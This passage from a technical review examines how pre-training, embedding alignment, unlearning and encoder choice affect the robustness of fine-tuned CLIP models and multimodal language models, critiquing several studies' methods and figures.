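A deep network can reach many different minima, so the theorem can't settle what happens in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore altered ImageNet in four ways and measured effective robustness relative to a model trained from scratch:

| Change | Kind of shift | Benefit from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Half the training images have a colour tint specific to their class; test tints are random | In-support | Close to zero |
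| Classes that are rare in training become common in the test | In-support | Close to zero |
| Only the test images have a tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| The test images are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Fine-tuning CLIP and another pre-trained model did not solve the problem of bias, even with a better starting layer taken from a linear probe or, for CLIP, from the zero-shot classifier.

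Natural shifts usually mix images that resemble the training data with images that don't. For ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the researchers trained a classifier to separate pictures that could pass for ImageNet images from those that could not. Across 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective robustness was much higher on the pictures unlike ImageNet's. On ImageNet-V2, which has few such pictures, no model gained more than 1.80 points of effective robustness, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs.

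Pre-training may still be useful on biased data even when it adds no effective robustness, because it can raise accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test. The rule may also have exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work on language models in which pre-training helped against misleading cues, apparently because the models learned more from the few counterexamples in the data.

### Removing the bias

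If pre-training and bias correction address different failures, they should correct different errors and work better together than alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where a model learns from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2012 and must classify images from 2016 and 2017. The model has to extrapolate to later years and, because some regions have few training images, avoid favouring the common regions. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50, then retrained its final layer on data with equal numbers of images from each group. Pre-training and retraining each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two methods also mostly corrected different errors.

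Another remedy is to fine-tune on a small dataset without the bias. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is often used to test how well models predict whether someone has blond hair. Of the people in it, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness.

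The researchers then edited a few photographs of women to give each woman the opposite hair colour. The dataset included both versions, so only hair colour separated the classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images gave high accuracy and much better robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst-performing group. The dataset contained no men, so the model had to extrapolate to them. Models trained from scratch on such data were also robust but needed far more images to reach similar accuracy.

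This remedy is promising and takes few resources, but it requires knowing the bias and being able to edit it out. Changing someone's hair colour is easy, but making matching pairs for two similar bird species that live in different habitats would be harder. An editing model might also leave traces that become a new shortcut.

### Which properties of the pre-training data matter

Pre-training data can also affect how well a fine-tuned model extrapolates. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied one property of the pre-training data at a time in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pre-trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and of a set of iNaturalist wildlife photographs, then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 camera-trap pictures from iWildCam. They tested out-of-distribution performance on pictures from other cameras and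 scored the models by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

| Change to the pre-training data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only 25,000 images | Lower, but well above training from scratch |
| Only 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 5 | Lower still, but above training from scratch |
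| Only objects instead of only animals | About the same |
| More classes with fewer images in each | About the same |
| Four subclasses in each broad class instead of twelve | About the same |
| Fractal patterns instead of photographs | Much lower, but above training from scratch |

The number of pre-training images mattered most, followed by how detailed their labels were. Pre-training on furniture and vehicles made an animal classifier about as robust as pre-training on animals did, although the animal images gave slightly higher scores overall. Realistic generated images worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at a million.

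These results don't transfer directly to image-caption pre-training. Most of the models were convolutional networks trained with class labels on at most 1.3 million images. "Diversity" meant more kinds of photographed object, and the researchers never added or removed a style such as drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did so with CLIP and found a very large difference in zero-shot accuracy on renditions. The iWildCam test also uses only photographs, so it can't show whether drawings in the pre-training data would help a fine-tuned model recognise drawings.

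Ramanujan and colleagues ran a preliminary check with CLIP. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, models pre-trained on YFCC, on LAION and on OpenAI's 400 million image-caption pairs all fell on the same line as ImageNet-trained models. OpenAI's dataset is far larger than ImageNet, so the benefit of more pre-training data seems to level off on this task.

Pre-training doesn't change the line on every task. Ramanujan and colleagues report no change on FMoW, and a change on DomainNet only for some pairs of domains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a benefit on FMoW, but they measured accuracy in the worst region. Their distinction could explain some of this variation, because pre-training should help most when the new domain contains something that the fine-tuning data lack.

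## Embedding alignment as a predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning

A CLIP model fine-tuned on drawings and product photographs may misclassify some pictures of an unfamiliar kind. One way to find out which ones, and why, is to search the pre-training data for similar images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) propose measuring embedding alignment, the similarity between the embeddings of each picture and its correct class name before any fine-tuning. They found that embedding alignment predicts the fine-tuned model's accuracy much better than the presence of similar images in LAION does.

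They call the idea behind this the Alignment Hypothesis. In its strict form, a fine-tuned model will be accurate on a new domain if and only if the original alignment was high. They also conclude that current fine-tuning methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pre-training and add few new features that carry over to other domains. Their results support the prediction better than this conclusion.

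### Two scores for the same picture

With f for the original image encoder and g for the text encoder, the two scores for a picture x of class c are

$$\text{AlignmentScore}=\cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c)\big),\qquad \text{PerceptualSimilarityScore}=\max_{z\,\in\,\text{LAION-400M}}\cos\big(f(x),\,f(z)\big)$$

where $t_c$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a lipstick". The right-hand score is the similarity to the nearest LAION image, which the researchers found with an approximate search. The two can disagree. A drawing of a lipstick might have a similarity of 0.92 to a LAION drawing captioned "free download", but only 0.17 to its own class name.

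The experiments use five datasets from DomainBed:

| Dataset | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | 5 | Four collections of photographs |
| OfficeHome | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | Camera traps at four locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Six styles |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a ViT-B/16 CLIP model, pre-trained on LAION-400M, on every domain of a dataset except one.
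2. Score each picture in the remaining domain with the original encoders.
3. Sort the pictures into bins by score and compute the fine-tuned model's accuracy in each bin.

Accuracy rose only gently with similarity to LAION, but it rose from almost zero in the lowest AlignmentScore bins to almost perfect in the highest. Every fine-tuning method in the study followed this trend. When the researchers split the images at a LAION similarity of 0.86, accuracy averaged 76.2% in the more similar group and 69.9% in the less similar group, although the less similar group did slightly better on VLCS.

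Teterwak and colleagues suggest that a LAION image that closely matches a test image may help little if its caption is unrelated to the class. This could apply even to the exact duplicates of some test images that they found in LAION. Accuracy on OfficeHome did correlate strongly with similarity to the fine-tuning images, which are labeled with the same set of classes as the test images. This fits the idea that similar images help mainly when their text is relevant.

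The comparison between the scores is uneven, however, because AlignmentScore uses the image's label and the LAION similarity doesn't. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", its AlignmentScore will probably be low, and the evaluation will count the answer "cat" as an error. The photograph's similarity to the nearest LAION image is unaffected by the wrong label. Because AlignmentScore needs a label, it can help to diagnose errors on a labelled test set, but it can't warn a user about a new, unlabelled picture.

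### Cleaning and splitting the test sets

Many of the lowest scores come from wrong labels. Teterwak and colleagues checked random samples of 100 pictures per score range in each dataset and found these shares of wrong labels:

| AlignmentScore | OfficeHome | PACS | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.05 | 100% | – | – | 65% | 33% |
| 0.05–0.10 | 45% | 46% | 55% | 35% | 14% |
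| 0.10–0.15 | 28% | 5% | 34% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.15–0.20 | 12% | 0% | 23% | 11% | 3% |

They therefore removed every picture with a score below 0.15. They also removed those above 0.4, which often show the class name as written text, because they wanted to test object recognition rather than reading. The upper limit removed at most 0.15% of any dataset.

The lower limit is a crude filter. It removed 12.41% of VLCS, although at least two thirds of the labels in each of VLCS's low ranges were correct, so many of the discarded pictures were probably just difficult. It also left a substantial share of wrong labels in OfficeHome, DomainNet and TerraIncognita. Wrong labels can cause correct predictions to be scored as errors, for example if a model recognises a bobcat in a picture labelled "coyote".

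The researchers then split the remaining pictures at an alignment score of 0.21. They call the part above this DomainBed-IP, for "in-pretraining", and the part below it DomainBed-OOP, for "out-of-pretraining". These names are misleading because nobody checked whether the pre-training data contained the pictures in either part. "Well aligned" and "poorly aligned" would be more accurate. The researchers chose 0.21 because accuracy began to rise markedly there, so the contrast between the parts may look sharper than it would with an arbitrary cut-off. They acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective, and they released the individual scores so that others can try different thresholds.

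Poorly aligned pictures often show much more than the labelled object. The researchers described them with VisDiff, in which a language model proposes differences between two sets of images and CLIP checks whether those differences separate the sets. In one VLCS domain, low-scoring pictures of cars tended to show historical architecture. Low-scoring beds in OfficeHome appeared in children's rooms, and low-scoring cats in DomainNet appeared with dogs. Each comparison used at most 30 pictures from each side, so any single description is weak evidence. An object detector supported the general pattern, as larger objects had higher alignment scores in every dataset except TerraIncognita.

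Captions could explain this, because a caption for a street scene is more likely to mention the street or the building than a small parked car. The embedding can therefore summarize the picture well and still have a low similarity to "a photo of a car".

### Accuracy on the two parts

Teterwak and colleagues trained every model on the full, unsplit datasets and used the split only for testing:

| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Difference (points) |
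|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 26.9 |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| Model also trained on the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 |

MIRO keeps the fine-tuned model's features close to those of the original. CLIPood averages the old and new weights and uses the text encoder to guide training. Standard fine-tuning lowers accuracy below the zero-shot model's on both the well-aligned and the less well-aligned pictures, but the drop is much larger on the well-aligned ones, where the zero-shot model was more accurate to begin with.

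The main evidence for the claim that fine-tuning exploits pre-training and adds little is CLIPood's 57.1% accuracy on the poorly aligned pictures. CLIPood does no better there than MIRO with weight averaging, an older combination, and scores 18.7 points below the model that also trained on the target domain. The researchers infer that progress on DomainBed comes more from preserving good features than from learning new ones.

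The model trained on the target domain also scores 15.2 points lower on the poorly aligned images, so more than half of CLIPood's 27.6-point drop occurs even without a change of domain. Small objects, crowded scenes and wrong labels make these images harder for any model.

A test with other encoders points the same way. The researchers kept the split based on the LAION-trained model but fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder pre-trained without captions:

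| Encoder | OfficeHome, well aligned | OfficeHome, poorly aligned | PACS, well aligned | PACS, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (LAION-400M) | 90.7% | 60.0% | 98.1% | 87.8% |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 88.1% | 57.0% | 97.6% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2 | 87.4% | 58.9% | 97.1% | 85.0% |

DINOv2 loses about as much accuracy as the CLIP models, although it was trained without captions and was not used to choose the images. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the encoders behave alike because they were trained on similar web data. That may be part of the reason, but the result also makes it less likely that poor alignment between images and text causes the errors.

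### How much comes from camera traps

One dataset accounts for most of the shortfall. Leaving out TerraIncognita changes the averages as follows:

| Datasets | Part | CLIPood | Target-trained | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Well aligned | 84.7% | 91.0% | 6.3 |
| All five | Poorly aligned | 57.1% | 75.8% | 18.7 |
| Without TerraIncognita | Well aligned | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.4 |
| Without TerraIncognita | Poorly aligned | 66.4% | 74.0% | 7.6 |
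| TerraIncognita only | Well aligned | 63.5% | 93.4% | 29.9 |
| TerraIncognita only | Poorly aligned | 19.9% | 83.2% | 63.3 |

On the other four datasets, CLIPood nearly matches the target-trained model on well-aligned pictures and trails it by 7.6 points on the rest. On poorly aligned OfficeHome pictures, CLIPood scores higher, 63.9% against 61.9%, so training on the target domain doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy.

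CLIPood fails badly on TerraIncognita, but poor alignment can't be the whole explanation, since CLIPood is also 29.9 points behind the target-trained model on the dataset's well-aligned pictures. The target-trained model was trained on 80% of the pictures from each camera and tested on the other 20%. It could therefore learn what the background at each location looks like and which animals visit it, while CLIPood had no such information about a new location.

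### Does fine-tuning learn anything new?

CLIPood improves on the zero-shot model by 9.0 points on the poorly aligned pictures and by 5.7 points on the well-aligned ones. Without TerraIncognita, the gains are 7.4 and about 0.5 points. Fine-tuning therefore helps more where alignment is low, partly because there are more errors to correct.

Counts from PACS allow for this difference:

| Part | Zero-shot errors | Corrected by CLIPood | New errors by CLIPood |
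|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 211 | 70 (33%) | 179 |
| Poorly aligned | 160 | 62 (39%) | 15 |

CLIPood leaves most of the poorly aligned errors uncorrected, as Teterwak and colleagues emphasise, but it leaves an even larger share of the well-aligned errors uncorrected. If fine-tuning worked only where alignment was already high, it would correct a larger share of the well-aligned errors. On PACS at least, CLIPood's biggest weakness is the 179 well-aligned pictures that it gets wrong and the original model had right.

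The Quickdraw results support their argument better. Zero-shot CLIP classifies none of the poorly aligned Quickdraw pictures correctly, and CLIPood reaches only 2.1%. SWAD, which averages weights during fine-tuning but doesn't pull the model towards its original features, reaches 7.6%. Staying close to the original model seems to reduce accuracy slightly where that model performs very poorly, though all these scores are very low.

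The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the DomainBed data. It averaged 28.0% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with the same method. They take this as confirmation that the methods depend on pre-training, which the methods certainly do. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and a small labelled dataset may be too little to train an encoder from scratch even if it is enough to improve a good one.

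The figures better fit the more modest conclusion that fine-tuning corrects fewer than half of the original model's errors on a new domain, whether alignment is high or low, and falls far short on camera traps and Quickdraw.

Reporting results separately for the two parts is still a good idea, because a single average mostly reflects the well-aligned majority. Poorly aligned pictures make up about 11% of the cleaned PACS data, so a one-point gain on the well-aligned pictures raises the average about as much as an eight-point gain on the others. *SHED* (2026), a newer fine-tuning method, reports 87.7% on the undivided OfficeHome dataset, compared with 87.0% for CLIPood and 82.4% for zero-shot CLIP. It's unclear from these averages whether the improvement came from difficult pictures or from those that CLIP already handled well. Because the scores come from the new method's own evaluation,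 they also don't count as a replication of the Alignment Hypothesis.

### Predicting an error without explaining it

AlignmentScore is closely related to the zero-shot model's own confidence in the correct class. If $s_c$ is the similarity between a picture and class name c, that confidence is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

AlignmentScore is the $s_c$ in the numerator. The full confidence also predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on OfficeHome and DomainNet, but Teterwak and colleagues preferred AlignmentScore because its scale is more consistent across datasets. Confidence depends on the competing class names, and DomainNet has 345 classes while VLCS has five.

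This measure of alignment ignores how well the other class names fit a picture. A picture can therefore count as poorly aligned even though every other class name fits it worse. It can also count as well aligned when another name fits better. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.25 to its own class name and 0.27 to the only alternative counts as well aligned, but at τ = 0.01 the right class has a probability of only 12%.

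On PACS, zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies about 96% of the poorly aligned paintings, cartoons and photographs, but only 37.7% of the poorly aligned sketches. The paintings, cartoons and photographs disprove the hypothesis's strict claim that a model succeeds only if alignment is high, and it is hardly useful to call them "out of pre-training". High alignment doesn't guarantee success either, since CLIPood gets only 38.0% of the well-aligned Quickdraw pictures right.

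One reason may be the class names. Pictures of people dominate the poorly aligned parts of both PACS and VLCS. People seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a person", so the phrase may have a low similarity even to pictures that clearly show one. This matters little when the model only has to choose between "person" and classes such as "dog", "guitar" and "house". The alignment score depends on the wording as well as the picture, so a better phrase could move an image from the poorly aligned part to the well-aligned part without any change to the image encoder.

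The researchers say they make no assumptions about how alignment arises. A low score could result from too few similar training images, useless captions, a small object, an unusual class name or a wrong label in the test set. These problems call for different remedies. More drawings might help with the first, for example, but wouldn't correct a wrong label. The pictures CLIP handled badly before fine-tuning are often the ones it handles badly afterwards, which is useful to know but doesn't tell an engineer which remedy to choose.

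### A wider test with 33 datasets

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, look for harder tests by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and evaluating it on 33 datasets, counting each domain of PACS or TerraIncognita as a separate dataset. They give each dataset an OOD score, the average of an image measurement and a label measurement. For the image measurement, a network estimates how far the dataset's images are from ImageNet's validation images. For the label measurement, CLIP chooses among the dataset's class names and ImageNet's together, and they add up the probability it gives to names not in ImageNet.

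The higher a dataset's score, the less it gained from fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.756. The image measurement alone had a correlation of only −0.099, compared with −0.608 for the labels. The combined score therefore owes much of its predictive power to new class names. Some of the results show how far it is from measuring what CLIP has never seen:

| Test set | OOD score | Zero-shot | After standard fine-tuning on ImageNet |
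|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25.8 | 54.2% | 69.1% |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides, two classes | 40.0 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.8 | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| TerraIncognita, location 38 | 52.3 | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| Food-101 | 85.6 | 80.2% | 50.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 87.5 | 52.2% | 20.0% |
| Oxford Flowers | 90.3 | 60.1% | 30.8% |

The tissue slides count as closer to ImageNet than sketches of ImageNet's own classes, though CLIP's accuracy on the slides is no better than chance. Food, cars and flowers have the highest scores of these datasets, but CLIP recognised many of them before fine-tuning, so they are out-of-distribution only for the fine-tuning data. Their large drops in accuracy show that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP forget what it had learned, which is a different problem from never having learned it.

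### Making CLIP forget a domain

Son and colleagues addressed pre-training more directly with unlearning, further training intended to remove something a model has learned. They continued to train CLIP on 595,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M to preserve its general abilities. At the same time, they trained a small classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise using the encoder's features, and trained the encoder to prevent this. They left DomainNet out of the 33 test sets so that methods designed to stay close to the original weights would not be tested on images the model had unlearned.

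A control model had the same extra training on captions without the unlearning:

| Test set | Original CLIP | Captions only | Captions and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Quickdraw | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Average of the 33 test sets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

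The forgetting is far from complete, except on Quickdraw. The unlearned model lost about a fifth of its accuracy on sketches and clip art compared with the control. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without renditions, it lost 55% of its accuracy on them. The tests and models differ, but an encoder that still classifies 45.5% of sketches correctly among 345 classes is a poor substitute for one that never saw a sketch. The unlearning also reduced accuracy on photographs, which is unsurprising because DomainNet contains photographs and the procedure treated them the same way as the drawings.

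Unlearning may have hidden the model's lost abilities rather than erased them. On PACS sketches, it cut zero-shot accuracy from 83.3% to 30.0%. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet then raised accuracy to 71.1%, close to the original CLIP model's 75.9% after the same fine-tuning. ImageNet contains very few drawings, so fine-tuning on it probably didn't teach the model to recognize sketches. More likely, the encoder had kept most of the information it needed, and fine-tuning made it usable again. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model could also have learned enough about shapes from photographs to separate seven broad classes. A direct check would be to fine-tune the unlearned model and one trained only on natural images in the same way, then see whether both reach high accuracy on sketches.

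Son and colleagues used unlearning because retraining a model like CLIP without certain domains is too expensive. Cost is an obstacle at OpenAI's scale, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues managed such retraining with 57 million images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also calls training from scratch the safest test, but notes that datasets such as PACS are too small for it. It suggests starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from images without labels or captions. This prevents class names from leaking into pre-training, but the encoder may still have trained on thousands of drawings.

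After unlearning, several fine-tuning methods did badly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Son and colleagues conclude that methods which rely on the original weights struggle with domains that are truly new. CLIPood's results don't support this well. It scored 45.8% on ImageNet-R after unlearning and 45.2% when it started from the original weights, so the cause of its low score was present before unlearning.

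### CLIP-DCA

Their own method, CLIP-DCA, tries to make the encoder aware of style while keeping style out of the classification. A multimodal language model proposes 512 styles, such as "pixel art", and an image generator produces eight pictures in each. CLIP gets an extra output layer, which learns to match these pictures with descriptions of their style. Training then penalises correlation between this style output and the usual output for classification. If $C_{ii}$ is the correlation between coordinate i of the two outputs, the penalty is

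$$\ell_d=\sum_i C_{ii}^2$$

A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that the two outputs are independent, because coordinate 1 of one output could still vary with coordinate 2 of the other. But the penalty seems to help in practice. Average accuracy was 49.1% with the style descriptions but no penalty, almost the same as the 49.0% for standard fine-tuning on the same source data. The full method reached 52.1%.

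These averages come from the unlearned model, as do the following results:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the 33 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 46.0% | 27.4% | 45.5% |
| Standard, ImageNet only | 69.8% | 34.7% | 43.6% |
| CLIP-DCA, ImageNet only | 75.3% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| Standard, ImageNet and captions | 70.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| CLIP-DCA, ImageNet and captions | 75.1% | 42.2% | 52.1% |

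The captions come from the same 595,000 pairs used in the unlearning experiment. Son and colleagues' main comparison is between CLIP-DCA with these captions and standard fine-tuning without them, and the difference on ImageNet-Sketch is 7.5 points. When both methods use the captions, the difference is 3.7 points. Adding captions to standard fine-tuning raises the overall average by 5.4 points, and CLIP-DCA then adds another 3.1.

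The generated pictures also weaken the claim that CLIP-DCA handles unseen domains. Their styles include "charcoal sketch drawing" and "cartoon simplified drawing", so the method shows the model new drawings before it is tested on sketches and cartoons. The generated pictures have no class names, but Kempf and colleagues found that even sketches of unrelated objects can improve accuracy on sketches. Son and colleagues also compared training settings on the same 33 datasets they used for the final results. Average accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 52.1% across settings, and they reported the best, so the gain of 3.1 points is probably somewhat too high.

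## CLIP encoders in specialist fields and multimodal language models

Some users apply CLIP to kinds of images that rarely appear on the web with useful captions. Son and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did no better than chance on tissue slides, and Wortsman and colleagues found that it performed poorly on satellite and camera-trap images until they fine-tuned it.

### What a low score in a specialist field can mean

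A zero-shot score can be poor because the image encoder represents the pictures badly or because the text encoder fails to connect them with class names such as "tumour tissue". A linear probe helps to separate these causes because it uses the image embeddings without the class names. If the probe does well where the zero-shot classifier fails, the image encoder has kept the information that the task needs. Full fine-tuning gives less direct evidence because it changes the encoder.

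The alternative to fine-tuning is to pre-train on image-text pairs from the field, such as scans with the radiologists' reports. The encoders can then learn specialist names as well as specialist images, and the training can cover conditions that nobody has labelled. But reports, like web captions, can omit things. If radiologists mention an organ only when something is wrong with it, the contrastive loss does little to train the encoder to represent healthy variation in that organ.

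A fair comparison requires fine-tuning the general encoder on the same scans as the specialist encoder. Otherwise, the specialist's advantage may come from training on more scans, and the experiment can't show whether the reports helped. The test should also include scans from a hospital that contributed to neither training set, because an encoder can learn the look of scans from one hospital's equipment. The camera-trap results in TerraIncognita had a similar problem, because a model could learn the background of a location it trained on.

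The same questions apply to accuracy by country or household income. Gadre and colleagues' tests on geographically varied photographs, for example, did not establish what caused the errors. Suppose a model recognises fewer stoves in poor households than in rich ones. It may have trained on few stoves of the type found in poor households, or a language filter may have removed photographs of them because of their captions. The test photographs may also be darker, or the stoves smaller in the frame. A table of accuracy by income can't distinguish these causes, but photographing different stoves at the same size and in the same light would rule out the last two.

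### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

In a typical open multimodal language model, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's vectors into a form the language model accepts. If the encoder produces the same vectors for two different pictures, the language model can't distinguish the pictures, however capable it is.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two encoders of the same size, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. They collected pairs of pictures from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

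The researchers then identified a visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair, so random guessing between two options gives 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a CLIP encoder, got 24.7% of the pairs right. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

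Newer models do much better, though still not as well as people. Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a web page that collects benchmark results, listed GPT-5 first in June 2026 with 86.33%. This second-hand figure is almost certainly accuracy on individual questions, because 259 correct answers out of 300 is 86.33%, and no whole number of pairs out of 150 gives that figure. Depending on how the 41 wrong answers are spread across pairs, GPT-5's pair score would be between 72.7% and 86.0%. People answer 4.3% of questions wrong, so their pair score would be at least 91%.

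A similarity of 0.95 also leaves more room for differences than the term "CLIP-blind" suggests. For two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

$$\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

Two unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, compared with 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6. If the embeddings of left-facing and right-facing dogs always differ by 0.32 in the same direction, a linear classifier can separate them easily. At the standard resolution, LLaVA's language model also receives 256 vectors, one for each patch of the picture, and a detail that barely affects the overall embedding may change a few of these considerably.

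### Do the encoder's weaknesses carry over?

Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, to see which details cause trouble. They then made a simpler test for CLIP models, which must match two pictures with two descriptions. The test has 15 pairs for each pattern, and random guessing again scores about 25%.

| Image encoder | ImageNet | All nine patterns | Orientation | Colour and appearance |
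|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 80.6% | 25.2% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| EVA-02, 5 billion parameters | 82.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 82.0% | 37.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 39.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and training sets help with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. The evidence is stronger for the overall scores, which remain low, than for any one pattern, because a single pair of images changes a pattern's score by 6.7 points. The test also puts OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a disadvantage, since most of the images come from pairs that this encoder separates poorly.

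LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models with CLIP encoders, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP. The correlation across the nine patterns was above 0.7 for both. This is consistent with the models inheriting CLIP's weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that they do, because orientation may be harder than colour for any model, even one with a perfect encoder and a poor language model.

Tong and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the encoder. They trained versions of LLaVA on CLIP features, DINOv2 features, or both. The additive versions blended the two encoders' features into one set of vectors, while the interleaved versions gave the language model both sets in alternation. The last column gives scores on a benchmark of how well the model follows instructions.

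| Model | Image features | MMVP pairs | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | Blend, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | Interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, higher resolution | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Interleaved | 28.0% | 82.7 |

Adding DINOv2 features raised the MMVP score every time, which supports the claim that the encoder matters. But every version of the original LLaVA stayed below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A model that always answers "left" to left-or-right questions would score 0% on pairs, because the two pictures have different answers, even though it would get half of the individual questions right. A rise from 5.5% to 16.7% could therefore mean that the model detects more visual detail, or only that it gives the same answer to both pictures less often.

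The improvement from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 suggests that parts of the system other than the vision encoder also matter. With CLIP features at the higher resolution, LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and about four times as many examples in its second stage of training. These changes raised the score by 18.7 points without DINOv2, though again only to the level of guessing. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 raised the number of correct pairs only from 37 to 42.

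### Reading the encoder without the language model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to a different cause. The study tested the encoder alone on visual tasks and compared the results with those of a complete multimodal model containing the same encoder. If the encoder alone succeeds where the complete model fails, the encoder can't be the main cause of the failure.

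One task is to identify which of four labelled points in a picture matches a marked point in another picture of the same scene, taken from a different viewpoint or in different light. The researchers tested the encoder alone by comparing the features of the patches at these points and picking the label with the highest cosine similarity to the marked point. They gave the complete model the pictures and a written multiple-choice question.

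They tested four encoders this way, each connected to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. Training the connection changed only the projector, so the encoder inside the complete model was identical to the one they tested alone. They also gave the complete model blank pictures, to find out how it answers when it can see nothing. The table shows accuracy for two of the encoders:

| Task | CLIP alone | Complete model with CLIP | Same model, blank picture | DINOv2 alone | Complete model with DINOv2 |
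|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in another view | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Same part of a different object | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Part with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Nearer of two objects | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |
| Matching art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |

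Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tasks, 50% on depth and art style, and between 25% and 33% on the 3D objects. The complete models score close to this or worse on most of the tasks. The complete model with CLIP does about as well on several tasks when the picture is blank. The answers also follow similar patterns with and without a picture, which suggests that the language model often defaults to certain answer letters.

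For five of the six tasks, the researchers used only simple comparisons of features, so the encoder's output must have contained the information in an accessible form. For the sixth, depth, they trained an extra network on depth data to read the information out. The complete model did not have this training, so the depth comparison is less fair.

The encoder may still be at fault on some tasks. CLIP alone gets 29.5% when matching parts with the same function, and SigLIP gets 24.8%, which is no better than guessing. Either these encoders lack the information or cosine similarity is a poor way to extract it. CLIP also trails DINOv2 by 28.7 percentage points at matching points between views, yet the complete models built on them differ by about one percentage point. Testing only the complete models would make the encoders look equally good, because the language model was using neither properly.

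### Which part to retrain

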